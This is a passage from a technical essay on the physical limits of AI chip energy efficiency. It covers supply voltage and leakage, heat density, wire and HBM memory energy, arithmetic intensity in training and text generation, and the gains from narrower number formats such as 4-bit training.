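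Ho and colleagues calculate their ceiling with a model that draws the supply voltage from a range of 0.1 to 0.6 V and leaves out leakage. They justify the omission by estimating that an 80-billion-transistor chip at 0.1 V would leak well under a milliwatt, which they compare with switching power at the H100's speed. But such a chip could not run at that speed. A transistor that leaks 2e-13 A when off, their figure for a FinFET, can carry at most 46 times as much when on at 0.1 V, or 9e-12 A. It would need about a microsecond to charge an average node, 10,000 times longer than the 100 picoseconds they take as a typical switching time. The low end of their voltage range is therefore too optimistic. At the range's geometric midpoint, 0.24 V, leakage would add only about 10 percent, so their central estimate hardly changes.

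Ho and colleagues also report a more pessimistic view. Suman Datta and two co-authors argued in *Science* in 2022 that practical chips need at least 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 V to deliver enough current. At an ideal subthreshold swing, lowering the gate voltage 0.2 V below threshold reduces the current about 2,000-fold. The other 0.3 V only increases speed. If this view is correct, lowering the supply voltage can improve energy efficiency only by another factor of 2, compared with about 8 by the minimum-energy calculation. The disagreement is over how slowly a chip can run and still be useful.

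Another reason to stay above the minimum is that threshold voltage varies between transistors on the same chip. A 30 mV difference changes the current only slightly when the supply is well above threshold, but by a factor of 10^(30/60), or about 3.2, when it is below. The clock must be slow enough for the slowest path.

*Minimum Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs* shows that the best supply voltage is proportional to the swing and that reducing the swing also lowers the minimum energy. Tunnel transistors could have a swing below 60 mV because their electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it. According to the National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011), many of the possible replacements for CMOS transistors then in development would face power limits of their own because they also regulate the flow of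 electrons over a thermal barrier.

### What low voltage costs in speed and silicon

Zhai and colleagues modelled a processor with a full supply of 1.8 V. At 553 mV it ran at 10 percent of full speed, and at 234 mV it ran at 0.02 percent. Most of the applications they examined gained almost nothing from going below 553 mV. Only a nearly idle processor benefited from the lowest voltages. A modern transistor with a lower threshold would lose less speed at 0.2 V, but the loss would still be large.

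AI workloads can make up for slow circuits by using more of them, because their multiplications are largely independent. Designers often aim for near-threshold operation, with a supply at or slightly above the threshold voltage, which provides most of the energy saving without the exponential slowdown that occurs at lower voltages. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* estimates that an intermediate voltage range improves power efficiency about eightfold, with no loss of overall performance on work that can run in parallel. Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues (2013) studied the limits of this approach by splitting a task over more cores as they lowered the voltage, so that it still finished on time. The overheads of splitting grow with the number of cores, and beyond a certain point they cancel the benefit of a lower voltage.

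Running logic at very low voltage can require far more silicon for the same throughput. Frank and Edwards modelled generic logic gates at power densities from 100 W/cm² down to 0.01 W/cm² and let the voltage vary. At low power, the best voltage fell to about half the threshold voltage, and conventional logic did 24.6 times as much switching per watt as at the standard voltage. These results are preliminary and cover raw switching, not whole chips. An H100 has a power density of 700 W ÷ 8.14 cm² = 86 W/cm². If the 24.6-fold gain applies at 0.01 W/cm², logic at that density would need 86 ÷ 0.01 ÷ 24.6 = 350 times the area to match the throughput of logic running at 86 W/cm² and the standard voltage.

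At present prices, slowing a chip even slightly to save electricity loses money. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimate that running it for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, at 700 W and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip ran 10 percent slower, its owner would need 11 percent more chips for the same work, which would add $3,300 in hardware, more than the entire electricity bill.

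The voltage that minimises a customer's costs is therefore well above the one that minimises energy. The gap would narrow if chips became cheaper. Ho and colleagues note that electricity already costs nearly as much as manufacturing a chip, excluding the producer's markup. The gap would also narrow for an operator with plenty of money but a fixed supply of power, because each improvement in efficiency would allow more computation, whatever the price of electricity. Supply voltage has stalled near 0.7 V partly for economic reasons, and an operator willing to buy much more silicon could gain some efficiency by running it at a lower voltage.

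### Heat per square centimetre

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The rate at which a cooling system can carry that heat away does not change the energy of an operation. It limits how many operations per second can take place in a given area:

FLOP/s per cm² = FLOP/J × W/cm².

In FP16, the H100 performs 1.4e12 FLOP/J × 86 W/cm² = 1.2e14 FLOP/s per square centimetre. An operator who reaches the cooling limit of one chip can add a second. This requires more silicon and longer connections, but each chip's FLOP/J stays the same.

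Heat has forced the chip industry to change circuit technology before. According to the National Research Council, chips in the early 1980s used circuits that drew power continuously. Hewlett-Packard's Focus processor dissipated a little over 7 W, then a very large amount. By the mid-1980s most designers had switched to CMOS, which cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30.

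In theory, Dennard scaling kept power density constant. With each shrink by a factor k, k² times as many gates fitted in the same area, each gate switched k times as often, and each switch used 1/k³ as much energy, so power density changed by a factor of k² × k ÷ k³ = 1. In practice, power density rose because designers put fewer gates between clock ticks, which raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved.

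Once the voltage stopped falling, the energy of a switch fell only by a factor of k per shrink. Power density would then have grown by k² × k ÷ k = k² per generation, which is a doubling at k = 1.4. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises 1.4-fold. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, and manufacturers began to put several slower processors on each chip instead of one faster processor.

In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 W the physical limit for air cooling. AI chips have since far exceeded that figure. Peak FP8 speed rose 8.8-fold from the H100 to the 1,800 W Rubin, the result of a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 2.6-fold increase in power. Rubin spreads its power over two large dies, while the H100 has one, so power density rose by much less than 2.6-fold.

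### The roadmap to 2037

If density continues to improve faster than efficiency, chips running at full speed will produce more heat per unit area. IRDS (2022), the chapter on conventional chips in the industry's 2022 roadmap, plots the throughput of processor cores both at their maximum clock frequency and at the lower average frequency that heat allows. Frank and Edwards interpret its projections to mean that smaller and stacked transistors could raise throughput per unit area 14.6-fold by 2037, while the energy per switch improves only 2.03-fold. Power density would then have to rise by a factor of 14.6 ÷ 2.03 = 7.2, which they state as roughly eightfold. At eightfold, a 700 W chip would become a 5,600 W chip of the same size.

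If power density stays constant, clocks must slow by the same factor of 7.2, from 3.18 GHz to 440 MHz in their example. Throughput per area then improves only 2.03-fold, the same as efficiency, so the extra transistors provide no further gain at standard voltage.

An eightfold rise in power density would bring the H100 to 690 W/cm², close to the limit of what cooling could handle. The MIT notes, from 2010, put the fundamental limit at about 1,000 W/cm² and describe a laboratory device that reached 790 W/cm² by pumping water through microscopic channels in the silicon. That device heated its silicon evenly, but a working processor has hot spots, so 790 W/cm² overstates what a real chip could average. Frank and Edwards doubt that such cooling is practical. They point to the Cerebras WSE-2, a very large AI chip that draws up to 23 kW and already needs an elaborate system of pumps and fans. Eight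 times its power would be 184 kW.

Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024) describe the same problem but are more optimistic about progress. In *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, they name the rapid increase in power density as one of the most serious issues, but expect improvements in speed and energy use to slow down without stopping soon.

### Dark silicon and stacked chips

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay idle because the chip has more transistors than it can power at once. Frank and Edwards estimate that if a die made with 2022 technology were packed as densely as possible and all its gates were active at standard voltage, the gates could switch at only about 1 MHz for each watt per square centimetre. At the H100's power density of 86 W per square centimetre, they would switch at about 86 MHz, whereas the H100 actually runs at 1.83 GHz. Such a die could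 run at the H100's speed only if most of its gates were idle in any given cycle.

Dark silicon weakens the economic argument against low voltage. A designer who cannot power all the transistors at 0.7 V has already paid for the idle ones, and can use them by running more of the chip slowly at a lower voltage. If density grows seven times more than efficiency, as the roadmap projects, the idle share will grow too, and near-threshold operation will become more attractive. Designers can also fill the spare area with circuits that each do one task efficiently and switch on only when needed.

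Stacking makes the heat problem worse. Manufacturers can stack several layers of logic, or memory and logic, which shortens the wires between them, but the stack has only the cooling surface of a single chip. If the cooler removes 86 W/cm², ten equal layers of logic can use only 8.6 W/cm² each, and at standard voltage they would together do no more work per second than one layer running at full power. A lower voltage lets the stack do more within the same limit, which is why Frank and Edwards extended their analysis to such low power densities. When memory is mounted between a processor and its cooler, the processor's heat passes through it. DRAM, the usual type of main memory, loses its stored charge faster as it warms, so it must be refreshed more often.

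## The energy of moving data through wires and memory

Charging the wires that carry two numbers to a multiplier can take more energy than multiplying them. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for roughly half of a processor's switching energy, and they think the share has grown since. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy in both wires and transistors, but shrinking them saves much less energy in wires than in transistors.

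### Why a millimetre of wire does not improve

A wire and its neighbours form a capacitor. The capacitance per unit length depends on the insulator between them and on the ratio of the height of the facing surfaces to the gap between them. If a manufacturer halves both, the ratio and the capacitance per unit length stay the same. In industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, Ho and colleagues found a steady value of about 2 picofarads (2e-12 farads) per centimetre, and the 2022 roadmap projects no decrease over the following 15 years.

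Thinner wires also conduct worse. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre, which slows the signal.

Wires between neighbouring transistors use less energy as transistors shrink, because the wires get shorter. But wires that cross the whole chip have not become shorter, because AI chips have not become smaller. NVIDIA's B200, for example, combines two dies, each as large as manufacturing equipment can print.

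At 2 picofarads per centimetre, one millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 0.2e-12 farads. Charging and discharging it once at 0.7 V takes

CV² = 0.2e-12 × 0.7² = 9.8e-14 J,

or about 0.1 picojoules (pJ). That is as much as 2,000 of the H100's average switches, at 48 attojoules each. Real data use less on average, because the wire's voltage changes only when successive bits differ. In random data this happens half the time, and each change uses ½CV², so the average is ¼CV², or 0.025 pJ per bit per millimetre. An H100 die of 814 mm² would be 28.5 mm wide if it were square, so a random bit would need 0.7 pJ to cross it. Ho and colleagues list 0.6 pJ for sending a bit across a chip.

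Low-precision arithmetic takes little energy by comparison. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, describes an experimental NVIDIA accelerator that performs 95.6e12 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 V when half its inputs are zero. Each operation takes 1 ÷ 95.6e12 = 1.05e-14 J, so a multiplication and the addition that follows it use about 21 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule). At the same voltage, charging and discharging a millimetre of wire takes 0.2e-12 × 0.46² = 42 fJ. Moving the two 4-bit inputs one millimetre would therefore take up to 8 × 42 = 340 fJ, or 16 times the energy of the arithmetic, and about 4 times with random data. The accelerator avoids most of this energy use because it is only about 0.4 mm across, with an area of 0.153 mm².

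Wires have also improved less than arithmetic from one generation to the next. According to *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a reader's notes on a Google paper, the energy of a multiplication fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, and that of an addition by 2.4 to 4.3. The energy of moving data along a given length of wire fell by a factor of less than 2. A drop in supply voltage from 0.9 V to 0.7 V would by itself account for a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.7)² = 1.7, so voltage may explain nearly all of the gain in wires.

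### From the register to the next rack

Chips keep data in a hierarchy of memories. Registers are the smallest and sit next to the arithmetic units. On-chip memory, usually SRAM (static random-access memory), holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors. DRAM, on separate chips, holds far more data but is farther from the arithmetic units.

The best-known comparison of their costs comes from a 2014 talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, based on 45 nm technology. Hennessy (2026), in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, still uses a version of his table:

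- A 16-bit floating-point multiplication takes 1.1 pJ.
- Reading a register file takes 6 pJ.
- Reading the three levels of on-chip cache takes 10, 20 and 100 pJ.
- Reading off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, as much as 1,200 to 2,400 multiplications.

If each access delivers 64 bits, registers use about 0.1 pJ per bit, the caches 0.16 to 1.6 pJ and DRAM 20 to 41 pJ. These figures are old, however. According to kevins981's figures, SRAM became only 1.3 to 2.4 times more efficient by the 7 nm generation, which puts a small cache today at very roughly 0.1 to 0.2 pJ per bit. DRAM became 6.3 times more efficient, and now uses 3 to 6 pJ per bit, because AI chips adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM dies that sits beside the processor and passes data through vertical wires called through-silicon vias.

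A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. To read it, the memory connects a whole row of cells to long wires called bitlines, and amplifiers detect the small change in voltage. Reading drains the cells, so the memory must restore the row afterwards. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) describes sensing the voltage change as one of the main uses of time and energy in DRAM, because the bitlines have such high capacitance.

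In HBM, moving bits takes more energy than reading them from the memory cells. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) cite an earlier estimate that when a processor reads long streams of data, 74 percent of HBM's energy goes into moving data inside the stack, 12 percent into opening rows and 14 percent into the interface to the processor. Their own model assigns 0.18 pJ per bit to opening rows, 0.25 pJ to the interface, 0.148 pJ to each layer a bit passes through and 0.2 pJ to each millimetre of wire. They checked the model against a published total of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation before the HBM4 in Rubin. Opening rows and the interface account for 0.43 pJ of that total, which leaves about 3 pJ for wires and vias.

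Measured values are higher. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a program on three NVIDIA H200s that did little but read memory. At 4.52 TB/s the memory drew 248 W, which is

248 ÷ (4.52e12 × 8) = 6.9 pJ per bit,

twice the published figure. Standby power and refresh may explain part of the difference, and the H200's sensor may also count some power that the stacks don't use.

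The same group tested 36 older HBM2 chips and found direct evidence that wires dominate power use. Reading data drew 3.1 times as much current as refreshing it, whereas in one kind of ordinary DRAM, refreshing draws the most current. The chips used 29.4 percent more power when the data flipped every signal on one set of internal wires than when it left those signals constant.

HBM4 offers much more bandwidth than HBM3E but saves hardly any energy per bit. Olgun and colleagues extended their model to HBM4 and calculated 6.24 pJ per bit at a slow setting and 6.73 pJ at 8 gigabits per second per pin. At the top speed they modelled for each generation, HBM4 uses between 0 and 6 percent less energy per bit than HBM3E. These results are extrapolated from HBM2 measurements, since manufacturers publish no electrical current figures for HBM4. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions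 for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, estimate roughly 40 W for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 GB/s, which works out to 3.05 pJ per bit. The energy per bit of current HBM is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two. The higher value is better supported, because its model came within about 5 percent of the power measured on the H200s.

An ordinary DDR5 memory module uses 12 W at 51 GB/s, or 29 pJ per bit, according to Ma and Patterson. That is in the middle of Horowitz's range for 2014, so most of the improvement in DRAM's energy efficiency in AI chips came from packaging the memory closer to the processor.

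The energy needed to send a bit between chips depends mainly on the length of the link. NVIDIA researchers reported 0.297 pJ per bit in 2022 for a connection between neighbouring dies, according to the publication list on NVIDIA's *William Dally* page. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) gives about 23 pJ per bit for active electrical cables, which reach up to 5 metres, and 5 to 10 pJ for optical links built into the processor's package.

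The table compares these energies with Rubin's FP4 arithmetic. At 1,800 W and its dense peak speed of 35e15 operations per second, Rubin uses 51 fJ per operation, including all overheads.

| Path of the bit | Energy per bit | FP4 operations on Rubin for the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| Register file (45 nm) | 0.1 pJ | 2 |
| 1 mm of on-chip wire, full cycle at 0.7 V | 0.1 pJ | 2 |
| Small on-chip memory | 0.1–0.2 pJ | 2–4 |
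| Neighbouring die in the same package | 0.3 pJ | 6 |
| Across a large chip | 0.6 pJ | 12 |
| HBM3E or HBM4 | 3–7 pJ | 60–130 |
| Optical link in the processor's package | 5–10 pJ | 100–190 |
| Active electrical cable | 23 pJ | 450 |
| DDR5 module | 29 pJ | 570 |

### How many operations each byte must serve

A chip can be energy-efficient even if its memory takes a lot of energy to read, as long as it uses each number many times after fetching it. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of operations a program performs per byte it reads from memory. If reading a bit takes e joules and the program performs I operations per byte, memory adds 8e ÷ I joules to each operation.

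Rubin reads at most 22 TB/s, according to NVIDIA, so its dense FP4 units stay busy only if a program performs at least

35e15 ÷ 22e12 ≈ 1,600 operations per byte.

This threshold has risen because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. For 16-bit operations, the threshold rose from 77 operations per byte on Google's TPU v2 (46e12 ÷ 600e9, by the specifications in Hennessy's slides) to 312 on its TPU v7 (2,300e12 ÷ 7,370e9).

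Rubin reads 22e12 bytes, or 1.76e14 bits, per second at full speed. Its memory would draw 540 W, or 30 percent of an 1,800 W budget, at Ma and Patterson's 3.05 pJ per bit. It would draw 1,180 W, or 66 percent, at 6.73 pJ per bit, the highest value in the model by Olgun and colleagues. Even that may be too low, because the modelled energy per bit rises with speed and each pin must carry 10.7 gigabits per second across Rubin's eight stacks of 2,048 pins.

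The H200's memory used 35 percent of the chip's 700 W in the test, and Adiletta and colleagues say that current AI chips reserve 30 to 40 percent of their power for memory. If Rubin's memory does need 1,180 W, only 620 W remains for everything else, or 18 fJ per operation at peak speed. NVIDIA's experimental accelerator would need about 24 fJ per operation at 0.7 V, so in that case Rubin probably couldn't run its memory and its arithmetic at full speed at the same time.

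Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, lets a chip use each number it reads many times. Suppose a chip calculates a square block of the result, b numbers on a side, and keeps the running totals in on-chip memory. At each step it reads b numbers from each of the two input matrices, which in FP4 occupy b bytes in total. It multiplies each number read from one matrix by each number read from the other and adds the products to the running totals. This takes 2b² operations, so the intensity is 2b² ÷ b = 2b operations per byte. Reaching 1,600 operations per byte requires a block of 800 by 800, whose totals fill 800² × 4 bytes = 2.6 MB. Doubling the intensity means doubling b, which quadruples the on-chip memory needed for the totals.

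Chips also use less energy per operation when they do more arithmetic with each number or instruction they fetch. In Google's TPUs, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers called a systolic array passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that this design reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per operation more than tenfold. According to Dally's figures for 45 nm chips, handling one instruction and fetching its inputs uses 30 pJ, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 pJ. An instruction that multiplies small matrices has the same 30 pJ overhead, but its arithmetic uses 110 pJ.

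### Training and generating text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, thousands of tokens pass through the model together, so each weight (one of the model's learned numbers) is read from memory once and used for all of them. The same is true when the model processes a user's prompt, a phase called prefill. To generate an answer, the model must finish each token before starting the next, so for a single user it reads all the weights it needs from memory again for every token.

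Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. An FP4 weight occupies half a byte, so a batch of B tokens gives 4B operations per byte. Rubin needs a batch of about 1,600 ÷ 4 = 400 to keep its FP4 units busy. With a single token, it could reach at most 4 ÷ 1,600 = 0.25 percent of its peak speed. Reading the weights at 6.73 pJ per bit would then use 8 × 6.73 ÷ 4 = 13 pJ per operation, about 260 times the 51 fJ that Rubin uses per operation at its peak. The energy for reading weights falls to 0.42 pJ per operation with 32 tokens and to 0.034 pJ with 400.

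Measurements by Adiletta and colleagues show the same pattern on the H100, which used about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation on large matrix multiplications and 10 to 1,000 times as much on small batches. When they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s, serving 32 requests at once, the chips drew 90 percent of their rated power during prefill but only 34 percent during generation. Generation used 32 percent of the memory bandwidth, partly because each chip held pieces of the model too small to read at full speed.

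An operator can put more users in each batch, but they then wait longer for each token. Batching also doesn't help with the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that the model reads at every step, because each conversation has its own. The cache grows with the length of the text, so reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, make it larger.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches to get the same reuse, because they divide much of the network into parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If a model has 256 experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and each token uses 8, each expert receives an average of one token in 32. The batch would have to grow from 400 to 12,800 tokens for each expert to process an average of 400.

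### Better insulators and smaller signals

Replacing the insulator around the wires can reduce their capacitance by at most a factor of four, because silicon dioxide, the traditional choice, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Chips that already use a better material have less to gain, and Ho and colleagues note that such materials are often too brittle for manufacturing. Wider spacing between wires also lowers capacitance, but it spreads the circuit out and makes the wires longer. A tenfold reduction, the optimistic end of the range in their model, would require both a better insulator and wider spacing, or something more radical.

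Sending smaller signals could save more. The forum post *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* points out that wires can work at much lower voltages than transistors. In a 50-ohm wire with 3 GHz of bandwidth, thermal noise is about √(4kT × 50 × 3e9) ≈ 50 microvolts, so a half-millivolt signal would be readable. Designers use several hundred millivolts because transistors need that much to switch.

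A chip could save energy by sending a small signal along a wire and amplifying it at the far end. Raising the wire to only 0.1 V from a 0.7 V supply takes C × 0.1 × 0.7, one-seventh of the usual energy, and using a separate 0.1 V supply would take one forty-ninth. But the amplifier uses the same amount of energy whether the wire is short or long, so small signals save energy overall on long wires but not on the very short ones between neighbouring gates.

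### Bringing memory closer

Stacking a chip in layers shortens its wires. Dividing it into N layers of equal area makes each layer 1/√N as wide, so four layers halve the longest horizontal wires and sixteen cut them to a quarter. Besides heat, Hennessy lists connection density, reliability and manufacturing yield as obstacles to stacking.

Smaller memory stacks save energy for the same reason. Adiletta and colleagues propose a version of HBM with fewer layers and storage blocks but the same internal bandwidth. Their best design would use 1.45 pJ per bit, 2.4 times less than the published HBM3E figure, but it would hold only 768 MB, compared with 48 GB for a full HBM3E stack. An AI model with 400 billion 4-bit weights takes up 200 GB and would need about 260 of these stacks, so the proposal suits large installations that spread one model over many chips. These results come from modeling, and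 nobody has built the device.

Ma and Patterson estimate that putting logic into the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three, because the data would no longer travel to a separate processor. They suggest running that logic slowly and at low voltage to limit its heat. Slow logic is fast enough for text generation because it needs little arithmetic per byte.

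Processing in memory goes further by putting small processors on the DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson credit it with 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. They doubt that it suits data centres, because DRAM manufacturing processes produce slow, power-hungry logic and programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data. These designs are digital, unlike analogue schemes in which the memory cells themselves do the multiplication.

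A chip can also avoid DRAM altogether by keeping the model in SRAM, as Cerebras and Groq tried to do, but SRAM takes up much more area per bit than DRAM. According to Adiletta and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's processors. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM. The approach is still useful for generating text quickly, and NVIDIA now offers Groq racks to use alongside Rubin.

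### Links made of light

An optical link has no long wire to charge. Nearly all of its energy goes into converting the signal to light and back, so the energy per bit hardly depends on distance. Optical links inside the processor's package would use 5 to 10 pJ per bit, between a fifth and a half of the 23 pJ that active electrical cables use. If such cables carried all of Rubin's 3.6 TB/s of traffic to other chips, they would draw 3.6e12 × 8 × 23e-12 = 660 W per chip, while the optical links would draw 140 to 290 W. In practice, shorter copper connections carry much of the traffic within a rack and use less energy than the cables.

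*Driving Down Link Energy and Driving Up Link Density in GPU Networks*, from NVIDIA's research group, argues that further scaling will require optical transceivers packed densely beside the processor. In 2025, Hot Chips listed this technology as not yet deployed at scale.

Optical links offer little benefit within a chip at these energies. Even if a wire uses the full-cycle energy of 0.1 pJ per millimetre, 5 pJ would carry a signal through 50 mm of it, more than the width of any ordinary die. Optical links also don't reduce the energy used inside a DRAM stack.

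### The reuse that a much more efficient chip would need

More efficient arithmetic makes memory relatively more expensive. At the ceiling of 4.7e15 FP4 operations per joule that Ho and colleagues estimate, which counts only the wires close to the arithmetic, an operation takes 0.21 fJ. Reading a byte from HBM at 6.73 pJ per bit takes 54 pJ. For memory to use no more energy than the arithmetic, a program would have to perform

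54e-12 ÷ 0.21e-15 ≈ 250,000 operations per byte,

about 160 times Rubin's threshold. Even then, efficiency would be half of the ceiling. By the block calculation above, the running totals would need a square of about 125,000 numbers on a side and 63 GB of on-chip memory.

Ma and Patterson expect processing in memory to make memory at most ten times more efficient. With that gain, 25,000 operations per byte would be enough. The block would shrink to 12,500 on a side, and its totals would shrink to 630 MB. Training can supply 12,500 tokens at once, but the matrices must also be large enough, and accessing that much on-chip memory also takes energy.

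Generating text for one user performs only 4 operations per byte, so today's HBM limits it to 4 ÷ 54e-12 = 7.4e10 operations per joule, however efficient the arithmetic becomes. Memory that was ten times more energy-efficient would raise the limit only to 7.4e11.

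## Number formats, specialised circuits and utilisation

Better transistors account for only part of computers' efficiency gains. Much of the rest came from design changes that reduced the switching and data movement needed for each operation. Frank and Edwards estimate the two shares by comparing ASCI Red, the world's top-ranked supercomputer in 1997, with Frontier, which held that rank in 2022.

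The supercomputer ASCI Red sustained 1.068e12 FLOP/s at 850 kW, or 1.26e6 FLOP/J. Frontier sustained 1.102e18 FLOP/s at 21.1 MW, or 5.2e10 FLOP/J, about 41,600 times as much. Over the 25 years between the two machines, the minimum energy of a logic gate fell by a factor of 200, from about 1,000 attojoules to about 5. Frank and Edwards credit the remaining factor of about 208 to architecture. Each factor is equivalent to an improvement of about 24 percent a year.

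The architecture factor of 208 is a remainder, so any error in the gate energies changes it. Frank and Edwards label Frontier's manufacturing process "3 nm", but its chips probably used an older one. If so, the device factor is too high and the architecture factor too low. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, so narrower number formats contributed to neither factor.

The industry's roadmap projects that the energy of a switch will only halve once more by 2037, so further efficiency gains depend mostly on design rather than on better devices.

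### A thousandfold gain in ten years

The most detailed account of what design has contributed to AI chips comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, traced the peak inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip from 3.94e12 operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000e12 on the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum named this trend after the company's chief executive. In 2024 Dally extended the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000e12. He split the gains into these approximate factors:

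| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The process contributed surprisingly little. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explained that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between "28 nm" and "4 nm", although the names imply a sevenfold improvement.

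The table describes speed, and efficiency rose by less. Dally puts the efficiency gain from the K20X to the B200 at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that power rose about fourfold. Even the 1,250 compares dense 32-bit operations with sparse 4-bit ones. Taking out the format and sparsity factors leaves

1,250 ÷ (32 × 2) ≈ 20,

or 28 percent a year over twelve years. That is almost exactly the rate at which computers in general have improved since 2000.

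The factor of 12.5 for complex instructions came from spreading the fixed overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. By Dally's 45 nm figures, an operation takes about 16 pJ when an instruction performs one multiplication and addition, but only 1.1 pJ when a matrix instruction performs 128 operations, a 14-fold improvement. Dally says the overhead is down to about 11 percent in NVIDIA's current chips. Eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1.

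In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold improvement from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined. By 2026 he thought designers had already taken some of the easy gains but still had room for several doublings.

### Why narrower numbers save energy

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication. It combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other in an AND gate, then adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 AND gates and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so halving the width should cut the energy to about a quarter. Dally's 45 nm figures are consistent with this. An 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 pJ and a 32-bit one takes 3.1 pJ, which is 15.5 times as much, close to the 16 times expected for four times the width.

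The energy used by the rest of the operation grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ and a 32-bit one 0.1 pJ, a ratio of 3.3. The energy to move a number is proportional to its number of bits. For floating-point numbers, going from 32 to 16 bits cuts a multiplication from 3.7 to 1.1 pJ and an addition from 0.9 to 0.4 pJ. Together they fall from 4.6 to 1.5 pJ, a factor of 3.1 instead of the 4 expected from the square rule.

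The narrower the inputs, the more of the work goes into adding each product to the running total, which has to stay wide. With the gate counts of van Baalen and colleagues, and a running total 11 bits wider than each product, the numbers for integers are:

- 8 bits: 428 gates to multiply and 185 to add, 613 in total.
- 4 bits: 84 gates to multiply and 18 × 7 + 3 = 129 to add, 213 in total, or 2.9 times fewer.
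- 2 bits: 10 gates to multiply and 14 × 7 + 3 = 101 to add, 111 in total, or 1.9 times fewer.

A move from 4 bits to 2 would therefore save less than the move from 8 to 4 did, even before any overhead.

Rubin's peak speed rises from 4 petaFLOP/s in FP16 to 35 in FP4, a factor of 8.75 instead of the 16 that the square rule predicts. Additions and data movement explain part of the shortfall, but they cannot explain all of it. If 72 percent of the energy of an FP16 operation followed the square rule and 28 percent fell in proportion to the number of bits, the total gain would match Rubin's. But the gain would then be 3.1-fold from 16 to 8 bits and 2.8-fold from 8 to 4, whereas Rubin's actual gains are 4.4-fold and 2-fold.

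NVIDIA's chips normally double in speed when the number format halves in width, as the H100 does from FP16 to FP8 and the B200 from FP8 to FP4. This is probably because the wires feeding the arithmetic units carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so numbers of half the width arrive twice as fast. Dally's own factor of 32 for going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers fits this better than the square rule, which would give 64. Rubin's step is larger because NVIDIA chose to raise 8-bit speed 8.8-fold over the H100 but 16-bit speed only fourfold, presumably since AI work has moved to narrower formats.

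This makes it impossible to divide Rubin's gain neatly between format and hardware. Moving from FP16 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin improves efficiency about 14-fold. An operator who changes the chip first and the format second would gain 1.6-fold from the chip and 8.75-fold from the format. One who moves to FP8 on the H100, then to Rubin, then to FP4 would gain

2 × 3.4 × 2 ≈ 14,

with 3.4 from the chip and 4 from the format. Both calculations are correct, so the hardware deserves credit for somewhere between 1.6-fold and 3.4-fold.

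### Training in 4 bits

Narrow formats save energy only if AI models still work with such coarse numbers. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, which allows only eight magnitudes. To cover a wider range, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits. Software can also clip the few largest values in a group, which leaves finer steps for the others. Dally says that with the best clipping point, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6.

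Low-precision number formats are harder to use for training than for running a finished model because small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. If the available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding always turns 0.3 into 0.5. Stochastic rounding instead picks 0.5 with 60 percent probability and 0 with 40 percent, so the average is still 0.3. Most recipes for 4-bit training apply this method or a refinement of it to the gradients, which are used to correct the model's weights.

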